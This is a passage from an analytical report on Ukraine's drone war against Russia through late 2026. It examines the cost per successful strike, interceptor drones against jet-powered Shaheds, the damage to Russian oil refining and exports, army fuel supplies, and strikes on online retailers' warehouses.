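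The FP-1's record also suggests that Ukraine's campaign grew mainly because it launched more drones, rather than because guidance improved. Fire Point's chief executive said in June 2026 that the drone's success rate had fallen from around 70 per cent to 10 per cent as Russian defences adapted, though she saw early signs of a recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. In December 2025, Euromaidan Press had reported a Royal United Services Institute finding that less than 10 per cent of all Ukrainian munitions reached a target. Yet Vakulenko (2026), in *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks*, judged from satellite maps of refinery fires that more drones were arriving than ever before. If the share that arrived was still about a tenth, the increase must have come mostly from launching more of them. Hoffmann likewise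 writes in *Missile Matters* that larger numbers have probably made up for individual drones' shortcomings. He cites some estimates of more than 7,000 Ukrainian launches in March 2026, though he could not confirm them.

Ukraine's attacks on Russian air defences must also have opened some routes for its drones. Tochnyi counted hundreds of strikes on launchers, radars and jammers, and these may have kept the arrival rate from falling below 10 per cent. Measuring the effect would require comparing arrival rates in regions that had lost their radars with rates in regions that had not, and neither government publishes those figures.

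The effect of foreign intelligence is even harder to measure. Planners need to know where the surviving radars are and which part of a plant is worth hitting. *Drone Disruption* (2026), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists shared intelligence, commercial satellite images and AI among the factors that have made precise attack possible for almost any state. AI guidance has probably made Ukraine's strikes more accurate and harder to jam, but other factors can explain most of the growth in arrivals.

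### The cost of one arrival

In June 2026 Vakulenko put the share of FP-1s that reached their targets at about 10 per cent, or roughly ten out of each day's production. Dividing the drone's price of about $55,000 by the arrival rate gives the cost of getting one to its target:

cost per arrival = price per drone ÷ arrival rate

| Arrival rate | Arrivals per 100 drones | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
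| 70% (the maker's figure before Russia adapted) | 70 | $79,000 |
| 20% (double the June 2026 rate) | 20 | $275,000 |
| 10% (June 2026) | 10 | $550,000 |
| 5% (half the June 2026 rate) | 5 | $1,100,000 |

So Russia's adaptation multiplied the cost per arriving drone by seven, although the price of a drone stayed the same. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day*, citing the BBC, gives a price of about $50,000, which would lower every figure in the last column by about 9 per cent. Neither price includes launch crews, planning or the attacks on radars that clear the way for the drones.

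The arrival rate is uncertain because the people who know it best sell the drone and have reason to overstate it. After an attack on the Kronstadt naval base on 3 June 2026, Fire Point's co-founder said video confirmed hits on four warships, but Janes, the defence publisher, found no evidence of a hit on more than one. Fire Point's admission that the rate had fallen to 10 per cent is fairly believable, however, because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance.

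A cruise missile costs far more than an FP-1. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* puts one of Russia's Kh-101s at millions of dollars. Suppose a missile costs $2 million, carries a 500-kilogram warhead and gets through half the time. The cost per arrival is then $4 million, about seven times that of an FP-1.

The cost gap is much smaller per kilogram of warhead delivered. The FP-1 carries a 105-kilogram warhead over 1,000 kilometres, according to ArmyInform's *200 Drones per Day* (2026), and would have to carry less to fly further. At a 10 per cent arrival rate, Ukraine pays about $5,200 for each kilogram it delivers, against $8,000 with the imaginary missile. If the arrival rate fell to 5 per cent, the drone's cost per kilogram would rise to about $10,500, making the missile cheaper.

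For flammable targets, the cost per arrival is the better guide. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia can’t protect its oil refineries from Ukrainian strikes* that a few small warheads might only damage the roof of a factory, but would have a decent chance of causing a large fire or explosion at a refinery. Even oil sites can withstand a good deal, though. Vakulenko found that two weeks of attacks on the port of Ust-Luga hit 16 of its 54 storage tanks but severely damaged only five.

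Hardened targets such as bunkers and bridges need heavier weapons, and cheap drones often serve only to help those more expensive weapons get through. The Royal United Services Institute found that Ukraine had often fired more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences before sending in cruise missiles or bigger drones. A hundred FP-1s would cost $5.5 million, not counting the heavier weapons that follow.

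### Defending a very large country

Russia has one of the world's largest air defence networks, but its refineries, depots and terminals are spread over millions of square kilometres. Bronk points out that the network works best when long-, medium- and short-range systems overlap, and that it loses a disproportionate share of its effectiveness when Russia spreads them out. For example, if three layers each stop half the drones that reach them, together they let through one drone in eight. If Russia moves each layer to a different refinery, half the drones get through at each one, four times the share that would get past all three layers together.

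Hoffmann thinks Russia has made this worse by refusing to move air-defence systems away from the dense ring around Moscow, probably because it fears bringing the war closer to the regime. In June 2026 that ring failed to protect Moscow's refinery. At least one drone hit one of the refinery's two processing units on 12 June, and at least five more hit the other unit and storage facilities on 18 June. In 2020 the owners had replaced several older units with two large ones built close together, which made sense in peacetime but left fewer targets for an attacker to find.

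Ammunition is another constraint. Bronk thinks Russia may be running short of missiles for the Pantsir, the short-range system that guards many important sites. Russia has turned increasingly to helicopters and to longer-range missiles, which it also needs against aircraft. Hoffmann doubts that Russia's stretched economy can produce many more air defence systems without cutting back on something else.

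Plant managers can also hang nets or steel mesh around tanks and pipes. The barrier may catch a drone or make it explode a few metres early, which helps more against a small warhead than a large one. But it's hard to enclose a whole refinery, and workers still need to reach the equipment.

### Ukraine's cheap interceptors and Russia's jets

Ukraine has had to rebuild its drone defences twice since early 2025. Its cheapest early defence, mobile teams with guns, did well while Shaheds flew below about a kilometre. According to the Ukrainian army's 7th Air Assault Corps, the drones then began crossing the front two or three kilometres up, where the gunners struggled to hit them. The share of long-range drones that Ukraine stopped fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to as little as 80 per cent that October, according to a German monitoring project quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS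 interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*.

Interception figures don't translate exactly into arrival rates, because a drone that nobody shoots down may still crash or miss. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts hits instead, and reports that 886 of the 5,131 Shaheds Russia launched in December 2025, or 17 per cent, reached their targets. The price of a Shahed is less certain, with estimates running from about $50,000 to the $193,000 that Russia was paying in 2023, according to leaked data reported in Scroll.media's *Ukraine Produces 3,000 Long-Range FP-1 Drones Monthly*. At December's arrival rate, Russia would spend between about $290,000 and $1.1 million on Shaheds for each one that reached its target.

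Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that ram a Shahed or explode beside it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts their price at $3,000 to $5,000 each and quotes Zelensky as saying that they succeed 68 per cent of the time on average. At $5,000 each and that success rate, Ukraine spends about $7,400 on interceptors for each drone it destroys, about a seventh of the price of even a $50,000 Shahed. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times Horowitz and Kahn's $35,000 estimate for the drone it would shoot down.

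Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says the country made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year. At $5,000 apiece they would cost $500 million, enough to buy Russia about two months' supply of Shaheds at the lowest price. Interception rates rose quickly, from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 89.9 per cent in March 2026, according to defence ministry figures reported in Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. Those figures cover missiles as well as drones. By early December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, was saying that his forces stopped 95 to 100 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather. At 95 per cent, Russia must launch an average of 20 Shaheds for each one that arrives, which costs $1 million even at $50,000 apiece.

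Russia responded by making the drones faster. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and shows the gap between launches and interceptions widening from June. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to see this coming. The jets fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour, while a propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 200. If radar detects a drone 50 kilometres away, defenders have about 15 minutes to stop a Shahed but less than five to stop a jet at top speed. Many interceptor drones can't catch a jet at all. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) explains that Russia had found a way past the cheap layer that made Ukraine's air defence affordable.

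In September Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet-powered drones, so more than 1,200 got past. It did much better on some days. On 30 September the air force reported shooting down or jamming 84 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*. By early December Drapatyi put the usual rate at 80 per cent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). But F-16 fighters shot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine downed, and Drapatyi warned that air-to-air missiles were running short.

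By late November, Russia's jet drones were getting past Ukraine's defences much more often than its other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones that week, while 255 jets and about 70 other drones got past. These figures imply that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jets and 780 other drones, so jets made up less than 60 per cent of the launches but almost 80 per cent of the drones that got past. Overall, about 17 per cent got past, which is close to the share of Shaheds that hit their targets in December 2025, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Even after Ukraine had spent a year producing interceptors on a huge scale, the jets had probably reversed most of the decline in Russia's success rate since the spring.

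### Do drones favour the attacker?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued in *International Security* that drones had not revolutionised war. They see air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders. Attackers try to avoid detection, defenders try to find them without exposing their own radars and launchers, and each new tactic prompts a countermeasure. In their view, unmanned aircraft are still vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, so they don't shift the advantage towards attack. They also argued that drones need expensive support and skilled people, which limits how much they help weaker states catch up, and that troops can still hide well enough to make close combat necessary. They tested their claims on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found support for all three claims.

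The evidence from 2026 fits the hider-finder idea well. The FP-1's success rate fell to a seventh of its earlier level once Russia adapted to it. Russia flew its Shaheds above the reach of Ukraine's guns until Ukraine built interceptors, and then Russia fitted the Shaheds with jet engines. Both countries' defences usually stop most of the drones.

But a defence can stop most drones and still fail to protect an economy. If Ukraine launched 7,000 drones in March 2026, a 10 per cent arrival rate would have meant 700 hits. The study covered only long-endurance drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and are meant to return. An air force that loses nine out of ten of those will soon have none left, but an attacker can accept the same loss rate for weapons designed to be used once. So the 2026 figures don't refute the study's findings, but they show that the findings can't be applied directly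 to cheap one-way drones.

The claim about weaker states holds up less well. Fire Point did not exist before Russia's full-scale invasion, and Ukraine now hits refineries its air force could never have reached. But Ukraine still needed years of attacks on Russian radars, foreign intelligence and a supply of heavier missiles to get the most from its drones, so the paper was right that a cheap airframe is not enough. Its view that an outside power can rebalance a drone war by supplying air defences also looks sound, given how much Ukraine relies on F-16s and the missiles they fire. In October, restrictions on American satellite services showed that Ukraine depends on those too, just as its interception of drones was improving, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

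The defender's advantage still does not extend to ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped only 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*.

### An unstable exchange

A $4 million missile is a sensible way to stop a $50,000 drone that is about to destroy a $10 million transformer, so comparing only the prices of the drone and the missile can be misleading. But the missiles run out. Horowitz and Kahn report that Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia was aiming to make as many as 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day. A defender therefore needs a defence cheap enough to use every night, and the cost exchange depends largely on whether it has one that can stop the drones currently flying.

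By that standard the exchange has not been stable. In early 2025 Ukraine gained the advantage over Shaheds by shooting them down with guns, but by the autumn Russia had removed much of that advantage by flying them higher. Ukraine regained it with interceptor drones in the spring of 2026, then lost it within a few months when Russia used jet-powered drones. These changes are evidence against O'Brien's argument that long-range strike and air defence adapt slowly. Ukraine raised its interception rate against jet-powered drones from 55 to 80 per cent in little more than two months, and Russia cut the arrival rate of Ukraine's FP-1 to 10 per cent roughly a year after the drone first appeared in public. O'Brien was right that Ukraine's strikes would keep getting through, but this seems to be mainly because Ukraine launches so many drones, rather than because Russia adapts slowly.

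Jet-powered drones have also made Russia's campaign more expensive. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) notes that they lack the older drones' main advantage, low cost, and expects this round of the contest to be expensive for both countries. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that, according to Zelensky, captured documents showed Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and other one-way attack weapons in 2027. That is about six times the cost of producing 100 FP-1s a day for a year.

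Ukraine spends between about $2,000, using a cheap interceptor, and $4 million, using the most expensive missile, to stop each jet-powered drone, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. Manufacturers are developing jet-powered interceptors and training AI to guide the chase, according to Kullab and Yurchuk (2026) in *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*. AI guidance could therefore help the defender at least as much as the attacker, because hitting a fast-moving drone is harder than finding a stationary refinery. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, thinks that designing such an interceptor is feasible and that the hard part will be making it cheaply in large numbers.

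## How much damage have drones done to Russia's oil industry?

In late November 2026 Russia's refineries were processing about half as much crude oil as they had two years earlier, mainly because of Ukrainian strikes. Yet Russia was exporting more crude than before. In October it earned about 65 per cent more from oil exports than a year earlier, because war in the Middle East had pushed the price above $100 a barrel. The strikes have badly damaged refining but done much less harm to the state's income. They have left drivers short of petrol, though the army has probably had enough diesel.

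### Why the published figures clash

Some published figures are the combined full capacity of every plant that a drone has hit. Others are estimates of how much capacity is offline, and others are estimates of lost output, based on how much less crude was refined than a year earlier.

Drones attacked 16 Russian refineries in August and September 2025. On paper, those plants could process 123 million of the 327 million tons that Russia can refine in a year. News outlets reported that autumn that Russia had lost 38 per cent of its refining capacity, a figure based on the combined capacity of those 16 plants (Vakulenko, 2025, *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*). The loss would have been that large only if all 16 had shut completely at the same time, but the Volgograd refinery, hit on 13 and 14 August, was fully working again by 25 August.

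Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* (2025) cites Reuters' industry sources as saying that 20 per cent of Russia's refining capacity was offline between August and October. Output in those months was only about 6 per cent lower than a year earlier, and over the first ten months of 2025 it was down 3 per cent. Output fell less than capacity mainly because Russia had refining capacity to spare. It could refine about 6.6 million barrels a day on paper but had been refining about 5.4 million, which left 1.2 million unused. Twenty per cent of capacity is 1.3 million barrels a day, and output fell by only 0.3 million, so idle units must have made up about 1 million.

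A strike can reduce a refinery's fuel output by less than it reduces its distillation capacity, because many Russian refineries can distil more crude than their other units can turn into saleable fuel. Vakulenko estimates that a plant that loses one of two identical distillation columns is likely to make about 30 per cent less petrol, not 50 per cent.

The figures clashed again in November 2026. Two industry sources told Reuters that attacks since late October had cut refining capacity by about 30 per cent, according to gCaptain's *Recent Ukrainian Attacks Have Reduced Russia's Oil Processing Capacity By 30%* (2026). Six days later, YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026) reported Zelensky's claim that 55 per cent was out. Part of the difference is timing, because Ukraine hit more plants in between. Reuters' estimates of 18 November, carried in The Jerusalem Post's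 *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, explain the rest:

- The refineries hit since late October had 54 per cent of Russia's capacity.
- Daily processing had fallen by about 45 per cent, from just over 700,000 tons to about 400,000.
- Average processing for November so far was only 5 to 10 per cent below the September and October levels, because the plants had failed one after another.

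Zelensky's figure probably came from the combined share of the plants hit, which is almost the same. It also happens to be close to the share of capacity that was idle. Russia can refine about 930,000 tons a day, so at 400,000 tons about 57 per cent was idle. But about 25 per cent had already been idle at the end of October, so the new attacks had taken out roughly 32 per cent of total capacity.

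A third figure from that month looks the same but measures the share of Russia's commercial petrol made by the plants under attack. Vakulenko estimated it at about 55 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Gasoline Reserves May Last One Week*.

Refining capacity that drones have hit may still be in use. Kpler, which tracks commodity shipments, estimated in *Ukraine's drone campaign pushes Russian refinery runs to 21-year lows* that Russia refined about 3.8 million barrels a day in July 2026, and that "refinery downtime and attacked capacity" came to about 4.3 million. The total, 8.1 million, is well above what Russia can refine, so some of the attacked capacity must have been working. Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have idled 42.74 per cent of Russian refining that month, a more precise figure than anyone outside Russia could know. *General Staff says Ukraine knocked out 42%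 of Russia’s refining* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) also reports a Ukrainian analyst's estimate of half, and a range of 33 to 40 per cent from Reuters' sources and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments.

### Refining from 2024 to November 2026

The amount of crude refined is a better guide to the damage than any of these percentages, though it is also an estimate. Russia classified the last public data on refining in late September 2026, so analysts estimate it from tanker movements, satellite images and industry contacts.

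The table combines several such estimates. The autumn 2025 figures come from Kpler's *Assessing the impact on Russian energy infrastructure from renewed Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025), except the one for late November, which is a Bloomberg estimate reported in MNI's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes on Russian Refinery Tracker* (2025). The June 2026 figure is the IEA's, reported in EconoTimes' *Russian Refining Falls to a 20-Year Low* (2026). The July figure comes from The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refining Falls to 24-Year Low After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2026). The last is from the consultancy Rystad Energy, reported in NV's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). Voloshin collected the diesel figures. A dash means there is no comparable estimate.

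| Period | Refinery attacks | Crude refined, million barrels a day | Diesel output, tons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2024 | – | 5.4 | – |
| August–September 2025 | 26 | 5.1, then 4.9 | 230,000 (average for 2025) |
| Late November 2025 | – | 5.3 | – |
| March 2026 | Mostly on export terminals | 5.2 at the end of the month | 240,000 |
| April–May 2026 | 26 | 4.6 in May | 217,000, then 190,000 |
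| June 2026 | – | 3.8 | – |
| July 2026 | 18 refineries | 3.6 | – |
| Early September 2026 | – | – | 175,000 |
| October 2026 | Two-week lull | 4.3; about 5.0 by the end | 160,000, later almost 180,000 |
| 23 November 2026 | At least 18 refineries since late October | 2.6 to 2.7 | – |

Estimates for the same month can differ by 0.2 million barrels a day, so small changes mean little.

In 2024 Ukraine could repeatedly strike only refineries near its border, in the Krasnodar and Rostov regions. Most plants kept working at least in part and recovered within weeks. By autumn 2025 Ukraine's drones were reaching further and hitting the same refineries more often. In October 2025 the IEA estimated that they had cut refining by 500,000 barrels a day, and expected Russia to process just under 5 million a day until June 2026 (EnergyNow, 2025). Refining instead rose back above 5.3 million within weeks,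 then fell to 3.8 million by June 2026.

After a break in January, Ukraine resumed its campaign in mid-March 2026 by attacking export terminals. Vakulenko describes the results as "generally unimpressive". The Baltic port of Ust-Luga stopped shipping oil for two weeks, and at the worst point the number of loaded tankers leaving Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports fell to half its usual level. But most of the storage tanks survived, and shipments soon recovered. In the second half of April, Russia exported about 3.8 million barrels of crude a day by sea, about 500,000 more than its average for 2023 to 2025.

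Ukraine then switched to refineries. It attacked them 26 times in April and May, as often as in August and September 2025, and did more damage. Refining fell by up to 700,000 barrels a day, or 13 per cent, compared with 480,000, or 9 per cent, in the earlier wave. Vakulenko found that the drones were also damaging the units that crack heavy oil into lighter fuels or remove sulphur, which often need imported parts. Part of the fall came from the large TANECO refinery in Tatarstan, which had brought forward some construction work planned for the summer.

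Refining swung sharply from week to week. It dropped below 4 million barrels a day after attacks at the end of May, rose above 4.5 million in early June, and fell again when drones hit refineries in Moscow and Tatarstan. July's 3.6 million was the lowest monthly figure since May 2002 and about a third below normal for the season. Refineries recovered during the October lull, then lost more than they had gained during three weeks of almost daily strikes. By 1 December, Bloomberg was describing refining as at its lowest since the late 1990s, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*.

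### Strikes against repairs

These swings come from a race between the drones and the repair crews. Bohnert's estimate of the repair backlog counts damaged sites. Adding the size of each loss turns it into an estimate of lost capacity:

average capacity offline = disabling strikes per month × capacity lost per strike × months to repair

Suppose Ukraine makes ten disabling strikes a month, each strike removes 100,000 barrels a day of capacity, and repairs take a month. On average, 1 million barrels a day would be offline. The table shows what happens when strikes or repair times double. All the inputs are invented except the 1.2 million barrels a day of spare capacity, which is roughly what Russia had in 2024.

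| Disabling strikes a month | Months to repair | Capacity offline, million barrels a day | Lost output after using 1.2 million of spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Doubling the repair time does as much damage as doubling the number of strikes. Ukraine can lengthen repairs without building more drones by aiming at units that need foreign parts or by using heavier warheads. In June 2026 the analyst Mykhailo Honchar noticed a shift towards Neptune cruise missiles, which cause longer and costlier repairs. Ukraine can also strike again before crews finish repairs. Kpler (2025) found that several refineries were hit every two to three weeks, often during repairs or a restart. In September 2026 drones hit a refinery in Perm just as it was due to finish repairs from an August strike. Because faster repairs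 would reduce the damage, Russia has a reason to spend on spare parts and repair crews as well as on air defence.

The last column shows the same delay as in Germany's nitrogen supply, because output hardly falls until the spare units run out. This helps to explain why July 2026 was so much worse than May. Bloomberg counted 17 refinery attacks in May and 18 refineries targeted in July, but refining was about 0.6 million barrels a day below its end-of-March level in May and 1.6 million below it in July. In July Ukraine was also hitting bigger plants, including Omsk, and damage from May and June had not yet been repaired. We can't tell from the figures how much each factor contributed, because losing 200,000 barrels a day for one month reduces total output as much as losing 100,000 for two.

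The formula works best when strikes come at a steady rate and hit working units. A drone that hits a plant already under repair takes no more capacity offline that day, though it may prolong the shutdown. The formula also implies that capacity offline will shrink soon after the strikes stop, as it did in October. Within about two weeks Russia was refining 5 million barrels a day, compared with a summer average of 3.8 million. Germany's repair crews also used pauses in the attacks on Leuna in 1944 to restore capacity.

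So most of the damage up to then could be repaired within weeks or months, and Ukraine has to keep striking to hold output down. The damage could become harder to repair as the plants wear out. Vakulenko points out that repeated heating and cooling stresses units and that emergency repairs leave them weaker. By June 2026 Ukraine had attacked the Ryazan refinery 15 times, and nobody outside the refinery knows how close it is to failing permanently. In August Voloshin expected Russian refining to stay 10 to 15 per cent below its 2020–24 level even in the best case, and the October recovery stopped at about that level.

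### How Russia has adapted

Russia's easiest response was to restart idle units, but some of its unused capacity is old equipment that nobody had decommissioned. Russian firms told Reuters that they replace sanctioned Western parts with domestic or Chinese ones, and distillation units generally return to service within weeks.

The government also lowered its fuel standards. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, linked the change to a wave of more than 30 strikes on at least 16 refinery sites in three months. Sellers may now sell petrol of the older Euro-3 standard, which allows more sulphur, as Euro-5. Refineries had previously left about a third of their light distillate out of road fuel, mostly exporting it as a raw material for chemicals. They could now put much of it into petrol, which helped a lot but is a gain Russia can make only once.

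Export bans keep more fuel in the country, and they work much better for diesel than for petrol. Before the strikes, Russia made almost twice as much diesel as it used, but only 16 per cent more petrol. With all exports stopped, it would run short of diesel after losing nearly half its output, and short of petrol after losing about 14 per cent, so shortages began with petrol. A ban on diesel exports runs until the end of January 2027, with exemptions that include sales under a deal with the United States.

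Imports could fill part of the gap in petrol, and Russia has brought in some by sea. Belarus has two refineries close to western Russia, but its state oil company sells almost nothing in Russia because it can't compete with subsidised petrol. The Russian government pays its own refiners to sell petrol at home for as much as 30 roubles a litre below its market value, and the Belarusian company doesn't get this payment. The subsidy also encourages people to buy more fuel when there is less of it. Vakulenko thinks there is a good case for abolishing it, but drivers would then pay much more.

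Stocks help for a while. In mid-November Vakulenko estimated that the petrol that companies had saved during the October lull would last the country about a week. Fuel also has to reach the right place. Moscow normally gets its fuel by pipeline from refineries at Yaroslavl, Ryazan and Kstovo. Drones had damaged all three by June, and the railways would struggle to carry enough fuel to make up the shortfall. Putin has suggested building refineries in the Far East, beyond the reach of Ukraine's drones, but they would take years to build and be thousands of kilometres from most of Russia's drivers.

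### Why crude exports rose

Crude that a refinery can't process has to go abroad, go into storage or stay in the ground. A country that pumps 9 million barrels of crude a day and refines 5 million has 4 million left to export. If it can refine only 4 million, it has 5 million to export, but less petrol and diesel to sell.

Russia's exports have followed this pattern. In the table, export revenue is what oil companies earn from crude and refined products combined, before tax. The seaborne export figures for June and July come from S&P Global (2026). The figures for revenue and total crude exports are the IEA's, taken from UNN for September 2025, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) for both Novembers, and gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026) for both Octobers. Several are calculated from the percentage changes in those reports.

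| Period | All crude exports, million barrels a day | Crude exports by sea, million barrels a day | Oil export revenue, $ billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | – | 14.6 |
| July 2025 | – | 3.4 | – |
| September 2025 | 5.1 | – | 13.4 |
| October 2025 | 5.1 | – | 12.8 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 11.0 |
| Late April 2026 | – | 3.8 | – |
| June 2026 | – | 4.6 | – |
| July 2026 | – | 4.3 | – |
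| October 2026 | 5.3 | – | 21.2 |

In July 2026 Russia was refining at least 1.7 million barrels a day less than normal for the season, and exporting about 0.9 million more by sea than a year earlier. So roughly half of the crude its refineries could not take left by tanker. Pipelines, storage and the number of available tankers limit how much more Russia can divert. If Ukraine could also keep the export terminals shut, oil companies would have to stop pumping.

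Among Russia's oil exports, Ukraine's drones have done the most damage to refined products. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) reports that Tuapse on the Black Sea, once Russia's fourth-largest port for refined products, has loaded none since August after months of drone attacks. Product exports from Novorossiysk were about 80 per cent lower than a year earlier. Meanwhile, Russia's earnings from seaborne crude were the highest in records going back to January 2022.

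### The effect on the budget

High prices have more than made up for what Russia lost. In October 2026 it exported slightly more crude than a year earlier but about a third less refined product, so total volume fell by about 7 per cent. Revenue still rose by about 65 per cent, because Russia earned over three-quarters more per barrel. Fighting in the Gulf had raised prices, and Russian oil can reach China and India without passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

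Hoffmann's standard, a comparison with what would have happened without the strikes, gives a rough idea of the cost. If Russia had exported as much oil as in October 2025, it would have sold about half a million more barrels a day, worth some $1.7 billion a month at $100 a barrel, or about 8 per cent of what it earned. It also lost the profit from refining crude that it now sells raw. But the rise in prices since October 2025 added about $9 billion to its earnings that month. At the old prices, Russia would have earned about $12 billion, a little less than the year before.

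The state gets its share of export revenue by taxing producers, and it pays some of that money back in subsidies. Bloomberg calculated that oil taxes brought the budget about $10 billion in October, net of large payments to support domestic fuel deliveries. In April and May, oil companies received about 700 billion roubles ($9.7 billion) in subsidies. Drones are not the only cause of this expense, because the subsidy compensates refiners for selling below export prices and therefore rises with world prices.

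Even with oil above $100, the Russian government expected a deficit of 3.2 per cent of GDP for 2026. The strikes probably widen the deficit somewhat, but the oil price affects the budget much more. In November 2025, when prices were low, Russia earned only $11 billion from oil exports. If prices fell that low again while half of Russia's refining was offline, Moscow would face a strain it has so far avoided.

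### The army's fuel

Tanks and supply trucks run mainly on diesel, so petrol shortages are a poor guide to whether the army has enough fuel. The estimates in Voloshin's article put Russia's diesel consumption at 46 to 54 million tons a year, or about 126,000 to 148,000 tons a day. At its low point in early October, production was still about 160,000 tons a day, enough to meet domestic demand if exports stopped.

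By late November, Russian refineries were probably producing less diesel than the country normally uses. Diesel has recently made up between a quarter and a third of their output. If that share still held on 23 November, they were making roughly 90,000 to 120,000 tons of it a day. Stocks built up in October would have covered the shortfall for a time. Russia also needs diesel that still flows at minus 30 degrees, but it has traditionally made little of it and paid a record price for it on 1 October.

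The army could still have enough fuel. Its consumption is secret, but if it uses a tenth of normal domestic demand, it needs about 14,000 tons a day. Even the lowest estimate of late-November production is more than six times that. The government can therefore supply the army first, as Pape would expect, and Voloshin thinks freight and retail will suffer most. Germany had no such margin between aviation fuel production and military need in 1944.

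Local shortages are a more realistic danger for the army. In June Vakulenko found serious petrol shortages in Crimea, other occupied territory and the neighbouring Russian regions. Russia supplies its southern front from these same areas. Later that month Ukraine struck the refinery at Slavyansk-na-Kubani, a major supplier of fuel to Crimea. A few well-chosen strikes on depots, railways and refineries like that one could leave some units short of diesel even if Russia as a whole still had plenty.

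## Can drones stop trade? Warehouses, ports and shipping

Attacks on trade have worked much better at sea than on land. In the summer of 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out roughly a quarter of the storage space of Russia's largest online retailer, but customers moved to its main rival and sellers stored their goods elsewhere. The Houthis, the armed movement that rules much of Yemen, attacked only a small fraction of the ships in the Red Sea from 2023 to 2025 and still drove away about half the traffic. Iran almost closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. But drones caused only part of the disruption at sea, and only Iran won a sizeable concession, which did not last.

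### Burning warehouses

Wildberries and Ozon run online marketplaces for other firms, and store and deliver many of the goods sold. Online sales make up about a sixth of Russian retail trade, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026), and each company has more than 5 million square metres of storage. On 18 July 2026 drones struck Wildberries warehouses at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and Kotovsk, in the Tambov region. The strikes killed eight people and injured more than 70, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Know About the Aftermath of Ukraine's Wildberries Drone Strikes* (2026).

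By 5 August Ukraine had attacked 21 of the company's sites and killed at least nine people there (OSW's *Ukrainian attacks pose a growing problem for the Russian economy*). Five more people died at another warehouse near Moscow (RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Strikes On Russian Warehouses, Including Wildberries, Leaves 5 Dead*). Ukraine first hit an Ozon warehouse on 22 August, and two nights later it hit four at once (The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Ozon warehouses in Russia's Dagestan, Adygea, Krasnodar Krai* (2026)). Meduza's *Three months after Ukraine began striking warehouses belonging to Russian online shopping* (2026) cites a count of 49 attacks on 36 sites owned by various companies by 24 September.

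Kyiv accuses Wildberries of supplying the Russian army with drone parts and other equipment, which also bears on whether the warehouses were lawful targets. But an analyst at the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that tracks the war, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the strikes hardly threaten the army's supplies. He thinks people overestimate how much of the army's equipment comes from volunteers and private purchases, and that the strikes are mainly meant to cause economic damage.

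Warehouses are much easier to destroy than refineries because a drone doesn't have to hit a particular column or pipe. They are also full of things that burn, some cover more than 100,000 square metres, and the same analyst thought they almost certainly had no air defences of their own in July. On 26 August Ukraine sent 19 drones at the Kotovsk warehouse, which it had already hit in July. Russian air defences shot down 16, and the other three burned the building to the ground, according to the regional governor's account in Meduza's *Wildberries warehouse in Russia completely destroyed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026).

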